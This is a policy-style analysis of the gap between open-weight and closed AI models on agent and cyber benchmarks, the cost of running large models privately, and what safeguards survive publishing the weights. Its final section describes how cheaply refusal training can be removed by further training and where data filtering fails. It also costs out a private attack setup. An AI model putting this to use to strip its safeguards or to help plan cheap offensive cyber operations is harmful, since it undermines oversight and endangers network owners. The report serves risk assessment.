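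| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond but is 19 points behind it on PortBench. Part of that contrast arises because scores can't exceed 100%, which compresses differences near the top. Treating each score as a chance of success and comparing the odds adjusts for this. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 have about the same odds on GPQA Diamond, but Opus 4.8's odds are more than twice as high on SWE-bench Verified, ExploitBench and PortBench. GPT-5.5 has twice GLM-5.2's odds on GPQA Diamond and five times its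 odds on PortBench. The gap therefore seems wider for agents, even after adjusting for the ceiling on scores.

PortBench is the most informative of these tests. An agent receives a working command-line program and must rewrite it in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. CAISI wrote the benchmark and has not published it, so no developer could have trained on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%, within the margin of error of GLM-5.2's score.

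Poor hosting can't explain the result either. CAISI downloaded the weights of both models and ran them on servers it controlled. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, as Z.ai seems to do for its customers, and checked that it could reproduce two of the company's published scores.

It is harder to tell whether the gap comes from the length of the task or from the test being private. GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 is small on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and large on PortBench, which is private. This suggests that public scores overstate GLM-5.2's ability. But Opus 4.8's lead, measured in odds, is about the same on both, which suggests that GLM-5.2 is simply weaker at programming tasks, whether public or private.

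### Short and long tasks in cybersecurity

The best evidence on long tasks comes from security, where developers have also set their strictest limits. In July 2026, AISI published tests of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had chosen as the most likely to lead in security when they came out.

The first part had 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen called for a technical background but little security experience, 25 for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

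The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole operation in a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent must complete a chain of connected steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

Both open-weight models fell further behind on this range than on the shorter, narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models for security work even when new. V4 Pro's lag on the range must therefore have been more than seven months, although AISI's summary gives four to seven for the two models together. The other ranges gave broadly similar results. AISI treats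 its ranges as weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has fewer of them.

These lags are also measured against closed models released up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were some of the largest advances AISI had recorded. AISI cautions that its findings are not a prediction of whether open-weight models will match them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the cyber range "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

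K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. But someone who wants to misuse a model does not need it to be reliable, and before K3 no open-weight model that the two institutes describe had finished the range. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The range has no defenders who respond, and its designers deliberately built a route through it, so success there is weak evidence of how K3 would do against well-protected targets.

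K3's results show a sharper limit on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Models earn partial credit for each stage they reach in turning a flaw into a working exploit. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the last and most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choosing. The strongest closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's score therefore overstates its value to someone who needs a working exploit, because it produced none on this test.

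Within about three months of the release of K3's weights, another downloadable model could complete a kind of task that K3 had failed every time. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, using flaws that Mozilla's developers had already fixed in public but not yet in the version people had installed. The two results are not directly comparable, because K3 was tested on Chrome's engine rather than Firefox, and a public fix reveals a lot about the flaw.

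GLM-5.3 was also the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of its index restricted to security. Its October score matched what closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is close to the seven months AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on the range, and longer than the four months AISI measured on narrow tasks. Six to seven months seems a fair estimate of the lag for long security work in 2026, though DeepSeek V4 Pro, a widely used model, was further behind.

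### Where the gap looks narrow

On other agent tests, open-weight models do almost as well as closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly trails the best closed models only narrowly on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives an agent a command line and a set of practical tasks. K3 had already led WebDev Arena, a public ranking in which people compare web pages made by two models. Neurohive gives K3's rating as 1,678 and Claude Fable 5's as 1,634. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that 44-point lead means people would prefer K3's page about 56% of the time.

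scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, looks at how far results like these can be trusted. Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Twelve of the 35 were tests of agents and eight were tests of coding. None covered security or work with very long texts. The author accepts that K3's coding is comparable to that of current American models, but rejects the idea that it is better overall.

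The same analysis contains an exception to the general pattern. K3 was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was four to five months behind on a provisional calculation of K3's ECI score, which covers a wider range of subjects. This suggests that open-weight models are not equally weak at every kind of agent task. The lag on the index is presumably shorter because its tasks are short and well known, and developers can practise on tasks like them. PortBench and the cyber ranges are harder to prepare for.

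Terminal-Bench scores also depend on the agent tool used with each model. Epoch AI notes that people submit version 2.0 results for a model together with an agent tool, and that some of these tools change how much the model reasons in ways a tester can't see or correct. Epoch's own table lists only the best combination for each model, so two models with similar scores may have run with very different tools. This makes the score a poor measure of the model itself and gives an advantage to the model whose supporters try the most tools. The problem matters less for limits on agents, since a determined user will also look for the best combination.

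The tasks can also be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as instructions that asked for too much or checks that missed something. Repairing these tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their order. Terminal-Bench rankings are therefore fairly dependable, but a gap of a few points between an open-weight model and a closed one is smaller than the error that faulty tasks can cause.

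Version 4.0 removed some of these problems. Terminal-Bench's developers fixed 19 tasks and dropped eight. They dropped two of the eight because every current model solved them in all five attempts, two because their solutions had become public, and two because models refused to do them. They also changed the computing resources available to agents, so comparing K3.1 Pro's score on this version with an older model's score on an earlier one can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

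### Why an agent stops

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI points out that the record of such a run does not show why. The model may have lacked a skill that the next step required, or it may have had the skills it needed but failed to organise them, for instance by forgetting earlier findings or repeating an approach that had already failed.

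GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at every level of difficulty but not on the range, which suggests that it is weaker at sustained work. Alternatively, it may lack a skill that the 70 narrow tasks didn't test, since one missing skill in a chain of steps can block everything after it. The way GLM-5.2 stopped fits this second explanation a little better. A model that was simply less reliable would be expected to fall behind gradually from the start, but GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model.

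To check whether one step or the length of the task caused the failure, a tester could start the model at step 12 with a summary of what it had found so far. If the model carried on from there, the earlier failure was probably specific to one step. If it failed again after a similar number of steps, the length of the task was more likely the cause. Testers could also give the model the difficult step as a separate task.

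How long a limit lasts depends partly on whether open-weight models fail because they plan poorly or because they lack a skill. A user can make up for weak planning with a better scaffold, for example one that keeps notes outside the context window, divides the job between several agents or asks a person for advice at difficult points. A missing skill is harder to make up for, though a person who has it could do that step. An open-weight model may therefore help an expert with a task months before it can finish that task alone.

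### Better scaffolds, larger budgets and repeated attempts

The choice of scaffold greatly affected how well early open-weight agents performed. METR found that DeepSeek V3 was very sensitive to its scaffold. METR now tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before measuring a model, and corrects failures unrelated to ability. CAISI ran its agent tests with one simple general-purpose scaffold for every model. It notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolding and token budgets. Even on plain mathematics problems, using an answer format that Z.ai recommended raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10%.

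Testing every model with the same scaffold is fair in one sense, but the results show less than a user could get out of a model with some effort. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not adapt the set-up to them. It is unclear how much more these models could do after months of such work. A good scaffold also helps closed models, so it shortens the lag only if open-weight models gain more from it.

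Larger token budgets also seem to help agents that are still making progress but do little for those that are stuck. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. On the range, GLM-5.2 stopped advancing before it had used all its tokens.

Someone with a cheap model can run it many times and keep the best result, but a few more runs help little on tasks it almost always fails. Beyond a certain task length, K2 Thinking failed almost every time on METR's tasks, even on some that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes completed. LessWrong user louismegatron found this by checking the results task by task, and withdrew an earlier claim that Chinese open-weight models could match most of their American rivals on METR's tasks by running twice.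 The claim assumed that every run had the same independent chance p of success, so n runs would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Under that assumption, a model that succeeds half the time would reach 75% with two runs and 97% with five. louismegatron checked the results after a reader objected that the runs might not be independent.

Closed models show a similar pattern. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last group, a single run completes 50% of all the tasks. A second run raises this to only 58%, and further runs can't raise it above 67%. Repeating a task also requires some way of recognising a good result, which is easy for a programmer with automatic checks but much harder for someone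 who has asked for a research report.

On "The Last Ones", by contrast, repeated attempts could help a K3 user a lot, because K3 has finished it at least once. If its true success rate is 10% and its runs are independent, 22 runs would give it a 90% chance of completing the range at least once. On a real network, however, each run would also give defenders a chance to notice the attack.

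## What it costs to run an open-weight agent

Twenty-two runs of "The Last Ones" with Kimi K3 would use up to 2.2 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $2,000 at a hosting company's prices. Keeping the work off other people's computers would cost much more, because K3 needs a server that probably costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Running a smaller model at home would also keep the work private and would cost less, but the model can do less.

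### Three ways to run a model

The most private option is for the user to download the weights and run them on their own machine. The user pays for the hardware and electricity, and nobody else sees the prompts or replies. The websites and networks that the agent contacts can still see what it does there.

A user can also rent accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, and install the weights on them. These are mostly graphics processors, or GPUs. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) puts the hourly rent at $2.49 for an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and $0.49 for the much smaller L4. The H100 rate is for spot capacity, which the owner can take back at short notice. The rental company knows who is paying and how long the machine runs. It doesn't need to read the prompts, but it might be able to because it controls the hardware.

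The simplest option is to pay a third-party host by the token. The host receives every prompt and sends back every reply, so it can read the traffic even if it promises not to store it. The model's developer sees the traffic only if it is also the host, as Moonshot is for customers of its own API.

### Fitting a model into memory

An accelerator works quickly only on weights that are in its own memory, so a model's size largely determines what hardware it needs. Developers have usually stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that size, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 TB.

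Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups, stores a scale factor for each group and rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 values multiplied by that factor. At half a byte per weight, K3 should need 1.4 TB. The published files take up about 1.56 TB, according to AMD (2026), which makes accelerators. The scale factors, at 8 bits for every 32 weights, account for about 0.09 TB of the difference, and some parts of the model presumably use more than four bits per weight.

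Rounding makes a model slightly worse. To limit the damage, Moonshot rounded the weights during the later stages of K3's training, so the model could adjust. Because the weights are already rounded, users can't shrink K3 much further. In a discussion on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open weights, one user points out that a "4-bit version" of K3 is the same size as the original. Rounding to two bits would save about half the memory but cause much larger errors.

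K3's weights would nearly fill the memory of 20 H100s. Newer accelerators have more memory, so fewer are needed. On the day Moonshot published the weights, AMD showed K3 running on a single server with eight of its MI355X accelerators, which have 288 GB each. That server is enough for testing but perhaps not for a busy service. Tom's Hardware reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, and for several servers under heavy traffic. Mozilla suggests at least 64 accelerators.

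A model with 27 billion parameters is about a hundredth of the size. At four bits per parameter, its weights take 14.6 GB, including scale factors. Epoch AI adds about 7 GB for the cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read, and 2 GB for other software. The total is just under 24 GB, so the model fits on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB, enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters on the same assumptions.

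Those figures allow for a context of only 8,000 tokens, which an agent can fill in a few steps. Epoch estimates that 20,000 tokens would require a cache of about 16 GB. That would leave room for only about 11 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 25 billion on the RTX 5090. Some newer models need far less memory per token of context, but a gaming card still can't support anything close to K3's million-token window.

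Unlike a typical 27-billion-parameter model, K3 is a mixture of experts. According to Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, it has 896 experts, which are small networks inside the larger one, and uses 16 of them at a time. It uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4%, to produce each token. But all the experts have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones. K3 therefore needs about 100 times the memory of a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token, but only about four times the computation.

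This is why K3 is cheap to rent by the token but expensive to own. A host can serve many customers from one copy of the weights and split the cost of the memory among them. A private user pays for all of it, even if the server is idle most of the day.

The same design makes small models fast. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Intelligibberish (2026) reports that the model produces 100 to 120 tokens a second on an RTX 4090, much faster than anyone can read. The source is an anonymous blog, which is weak evidence, but the speed is plausible for so few active parameters.

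### How much ability smaller hardware costs

Mozilla's September report compares the best open-weight models that fit on different hardware, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Hardware | Best open-weight score | Points behind the closed leader |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | about 60 | 3 |
| One server | 52.6 | 10 |
| One GPU | 40 | 23 |

Most estimates that put open-weight models only a few months behind apply to the first row. The second row depends on which server is used. AMD fitted K3 on a single machine, so Mozilla must have assumed a smaller server or wanted room for many users. As servers with more memory become common, the difference between the first two rows should shrink. The gap is much wider in the third row, which matters to people who want to run an agent at home.

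In 2025, Epoch estimated how many months the best open-weight models that home users can run on one gaming card lag behind the best models of any kind, using data up to the release of GPT-5 that August. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven months on two question-answering tests, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. Epoch warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

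Mozilla's figures allow a rough update. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that closed models first reached 51 points on the index in March 2026, with GPT-5.4, and that Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 by mid-June. If closed models improved at the same rate before March, they passed 40 points around November 2025. If they improved half as fast, they passed 40 in about July 2025. Mozilla's data ends in September 2026, so the lag for one GPU was then roughly 10 to 14 months.

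That estimate depends on an extrapolation, and Mozilla used a slightly later version of the index. The estimate may also be too short for gaming cards, since "one GPU" could include data-centre GPUs with several times as much memory. Still, the lag for home users seems to have grown since 2025, when Epoch found signs that small models were catching up. One likely reason is that the best open-weight models have become too large for home hardware. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters, and K3 has nearly seven times as many.

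Scores on well-known tests can make the home user's position look better than this. Intelligibberish reports a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model for a gaming card, while GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% when CAISI tested it. The two results come from different testers and probably different scaffolds, so they don't reliably show that Qwen is ahead.

### What hosts charge

AISI calculated the cost of its security tests from the developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens on the cyber range cost about $85 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

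A cheap run isn't worth much if the agent gets stuck early, as V4 Pro did, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. That makes V4 Pro about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 for a solved task, compared with about 70 times cheaper for a full run. The gap may be smaller because V4 Pro needed more tokens to reach the same result, or because the two tests differed in how much of the text the models had already processed.

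The difference can be even larger. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), where agents answered questions about data, GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task and a GLM model cost $0.055, at the list prices of 6 October 2026. Some of the difference comes from how the models behaved, and a low cost can be a sign that the agent gave up. Models that investigated a question at length cost an average of $1.97 per task, while those that answered too early or stopped too soon cost less than $0.20.

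Prices per token also need care because hosts charge different rates for different kinds of token. Fresh input is text that is new to the model. Cached input is text it has already processed, such as the earlier part of a task's record, and is usually much cheaper. Output is the most expensive. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, finds that with K3 at its lowest reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill.

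Prices of $3 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output would produce that split. At those prices, K3 costs an average of $1.01 per million tokens at the lowest effort. At the highest effort the average falls to $0.75, because even more of the tokens are cached.

At these prices, K3 costs more than at least one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists Sol's rates as $2 for fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, each a third less than K3's. OpenAI also charges $2.50 for input that it adds to the cache, which reduces the saving slightly. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Price alone may not be a reason to leave a closed model for people who could use either kind,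 but people whom a closed model refuses to serve don't have that choice.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. If the price falls by 40% while the number of tokens rises by two-thirds, the task costs the same.

Agents use tokens quickly because the scaffold sends the record of the task back to the model at every step. If each step adds k tokens to the record, then over n steps the model processes about

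k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. At 2,000 tokens per step, a task of 100 steps takes about 10 million tokens and one of 200 steps takes about 40 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens. The discount for cached input makes this much more affordable, and a scaffold can save more by replacing old parts of the record with a summary, but long tasks remain disproportionately expensive.

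Newer models also produce longer outputs. Epoch's study of gaming cards cited its earlier finding that the average length of reasoning models' output was growing fivefold each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that this burden will last. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so each advance costs more to use. Epoch replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Both could be right, since Ord is concerned with the newest abilities and Epoch with a fixed level. Epoch's measure is more relevant here because an autonomy limit usually covers a particular ability.

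Estimates of how fast tokens are getting cheaper vary widely. Epoch's review of its 2025 work reports that the price per token for equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price of a given level of ability fell more slowly, by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Zhu combined 21,024 advertised prices with a scale of ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores.

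Almost all of that fall came from new models that could do more at similar prices. Developers cut the prices of existing models by only 7% a year. Half of the fall happened in two months of 2025, and prices at a fixed level of ability did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu and Epoch disagree partly because Zhu measures prices across the whole market, while Epoch looks for the lowest price at a given level of ability.

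Estimates that include the number of tokens differ more. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch's David Roodman and Luke Emberson put the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023, or 47% a quarter, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. For each score on five benchmarks, they found the cheapest model that reached it and counted all the tokens it used. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question at a certain score on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

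Costs also fall fastest soon after a level of ability first appears. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that they drop by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would cut costs about 75-fold and fivefold, respectively. If this also applied to agents, the cost of using a newly copied ability would fall sharply while a developer's limit on it was losing its effect.

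The five benchmarks, however, consist of mathematics, science questions, chess and other puzzles. METR (2026) points out another limitation, that such measures give a finite cost only for models that can reach the chosen score. If a model never finishes a task, there is no cost per completed task to report, even if its tokens are cheap.

Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish whether it was falling. One version of the calculation shows the price rising 36% a year, another shows it more than doubling, and a third shows it falling 38%. All three results are consistent with no change. The main problem is the data. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model used only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to earlier months. The calculation also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's study.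 It therefore can't confirm or refute the 13-fold fall.

For long agent tasks, the evidence is thinner but mostly points to falling costs. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, calculated how long a task models could complete for a set fraction of what a person would cost. Even under strict cost caps, that length doubled about every three months. AISI's cost comparison is more directly relevant to open-weight models. GLM-5.2, which is open-weight, did the same tasks as Opus 4.6 for two-fifths of the cost, four months later. If that continued, costs would fall about 15-fold a year, but one pair of models is not enough to establish a trend, and the comparison includes only tasks that both could already do reliably.

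Total spending on agents may still rise. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* reports that the research firm Gartner expects the computing cost of a process run by agents to grow more than fivefold by 2028. That can happen even as each kind of task gets cheaper, because people give agents longer and harder work.

### Hardware and memory prices

Tokens have become cheaper, but the memory that large models need has become more expensive. *Memory as a Wasting Asset* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research figures, published in November 2025, in which a 32 GB module of DDR5, the memory in ordinary computers, rises from $149 to $239. It also cites TrendForce's figures for flash storage, where prices rose by 33% to 38% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 70% to 75% in the second, more than doubling in six months.

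Accelerators use faster, more expensive memory. Epoch's 2024 estimate for the memory in Nvidia's B200 was $14 to $17 per gigabyte. At that price, enough memory to hold K3 would have cost the manufacturer about $22,000 to $27,000. Buyers pay far more, because the price of an accelerator also covers the processor, other parts and a large profit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in May 2026 that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. It also reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, which could push up rents and hosting prices.

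A patient user could run K3 from ordinary memory instead of on accelerators. Enough memory to hold the model would cost about $12,000, at $239 for 32 GB. To produce one token, the computer has to read K3's 104 billion active parameters, or about 52 GB at four bits each. A server that can read 500 GB a second would manage at most about ten tokens a second, and would also be slow to read new input. That is too slow for a commercial service, but someone who only needs a result by next week might accept it.

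Epoch priced the RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in 2025. Rising memory prices may have raised the price of such cards since, but this has little effect on the cost of running one for several years.

### A monthly budget

Suppose an agent runs all day, every day, for a 30-day month and uses 100 million tokens a day, as much as one full run on AISI's range. The budget for K3 rests on these assumptions:

- The tokens divide as they did for the coding agent at low effort, into about 7% fresh input, 90% cached input and 4% output.
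- The host charges $3, $0.30 and $15 per million tokens for the three kinds.
- A server with eight accelerators costs $500,000, a round figure and not a quoted price. It lasts four years and has no resale value.
- The server and its cooling draw 15 kW, and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.
- Staff, premises and interest cost nothing.

The host would charge about $101 a day per agent, or $3,020 a month. The server's owner would pay $10,420 a month for the hardware and $1,620 for electricity, or about $12,000 in total. Owning the server becomes cheaper once it serves four busy agents, and it could probably serve many more.

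If a home set-up uses a $2,500 gaming card in a computer that otherwise costs $1,500, and both last three years, the hardware comes to $111 a month. Electricity for a constant draw of 700 watts adds $76. At 100 tokens a second, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B would produce the day's output in about ten hours. The card would still handle tasks with a long record poorly, so this budget is for a weaker agent doing shorter work.

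The table adds other set-ups for the same 100 million tokens a day. The costs for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are AISI's figures for one range run, multiplied by 30.

| Set-up | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, hosted | $36 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, on an owned gaming card | $190 |
| GLM-5.2, hosted | $1,380 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model | $2,550 |
| Kimi K3, hosted | $3,020 |
| Kimi K3, on an owned server | $12,000 |
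| Kimi K3, on 24 rented H100s | $43,000 |

The hosted version of V4 Pro costs less than the electricity for the home computer. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's prices vary with the time of day, so V4 Pro's price may too, but it would be cheap even at several times the rate used here. People who run a small model at home are therefore paying for privacy or control and can't expect to save money.

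For a single job, renting hardware to run K3 is a better choice than its monthly cost suggests. Three servers with eight H100s each cost about $1,430 a day in total, and the user can stop paying when the job is done. A criminal group or a small company could afford that, provided it could find 24 GPUs at the spot price and get K3 to run well on them. An amateur with a few hundred dollars would have to use a host that can read the traffic, or run a model at home that may be a year behind the best closed ones.

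The budget leaves out the work of setting everything up. Business Standard (2026) reports Mozilla's finding that 51% of organisations adopting open-weight models got them into regular use, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap to tools and trust rather than the models' ability. With support from an established technology vendor, the share rose to 67%. A company has to satisfy its lawyers and keep a service running for its customers, but someone running one agent for their own purposes can tolerate crashes and doesn't need anyone's approval.

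## What control remains after the weights are public

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of open-weight models. The framework was written for Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. After publication, control depends on what the developer put into the weights or left out of them, and on the companies and governments that can make a copy harder to get or run.

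### Refusals are easy to remove

Every downloaded copy of a model keeps its refusal training, but a little extra training can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises several experiments that showed this. In one, researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model. People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it further on ordinary data.

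Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as that model, so it would cost more to retrain. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But if one group shares its altered copy, others don't have to retrain the model themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and someone who downloads one of those doesn't need to know how to train a model.

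Kimi K3's safeguards may not prevent misuse even when users leave them in place. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploits and offensive operations in tests by AISI and CAISI.

A developer's safety tests are also less informative if users can remove refusals. Toh and Jain point out that these tests cover only the published model, and nobody has to repeat them on the altered copies people share. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a model can do after deliberate tampering.

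Some researchers are working on training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues think these methods can at best increase the amount of training needed to remove a safeguard, since enough further training can undo any of them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. Data filtering tries to keep the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. Before training, the developer runs the training text through a series of checks and removes documents on the dangerous subject. To restore the knowledge, a user has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is more work than undoing a refusal.

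In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biological threats. Their filter greatly reduced what the models knew about the subject, and running it took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filter also discarded many harmless documents. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. This is a serious weakness for agents, because an agent with a search tool can look up what its training left out.

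Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but also one in which it had little effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers often don't publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another failed. The successes came mostly from removing whole fields of science or engineering. Filtering out narrow scientific topics, or habits such as toxic language, did not give lasting protection. Larger models may need stricter filters, since they can learn more from fewer examples.

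Security is particularly hard to filter because fixing flaws and exploiting them require much the same knowledge. A developer that removed everything an attacker could use would probably produce a model that was bad at programming, one of the main things customers want from an agent.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published a rare comparison of the same model trained with and without security material. In October, amid growing concern about AI-assisted attacks, it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the fullest account, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement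 learning, then removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

It then ran both versions on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at running code of its own choosing with the software's usual protections on. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81.0% and K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

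The released model is therefore far better at writing exploits than K3, despite the cuts. Moonshot's additional training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by about a sixth. Most of the improvement came from training that Moonshot kept, which suggests that skill at exploits largely comes with skill at programming.

Even the small effect of the cuts is uncertain, because the test seems to have very few tasks. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 57.1% on the same test and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%. Those scores and the three for Moonshot's own models all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If there are 21 tasks, the uncut version solved 19, the released version 17, and K3 seven. The two-task difference between the uncut and released versions could easily be luck, but the improvement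 over K3 is too large for that.

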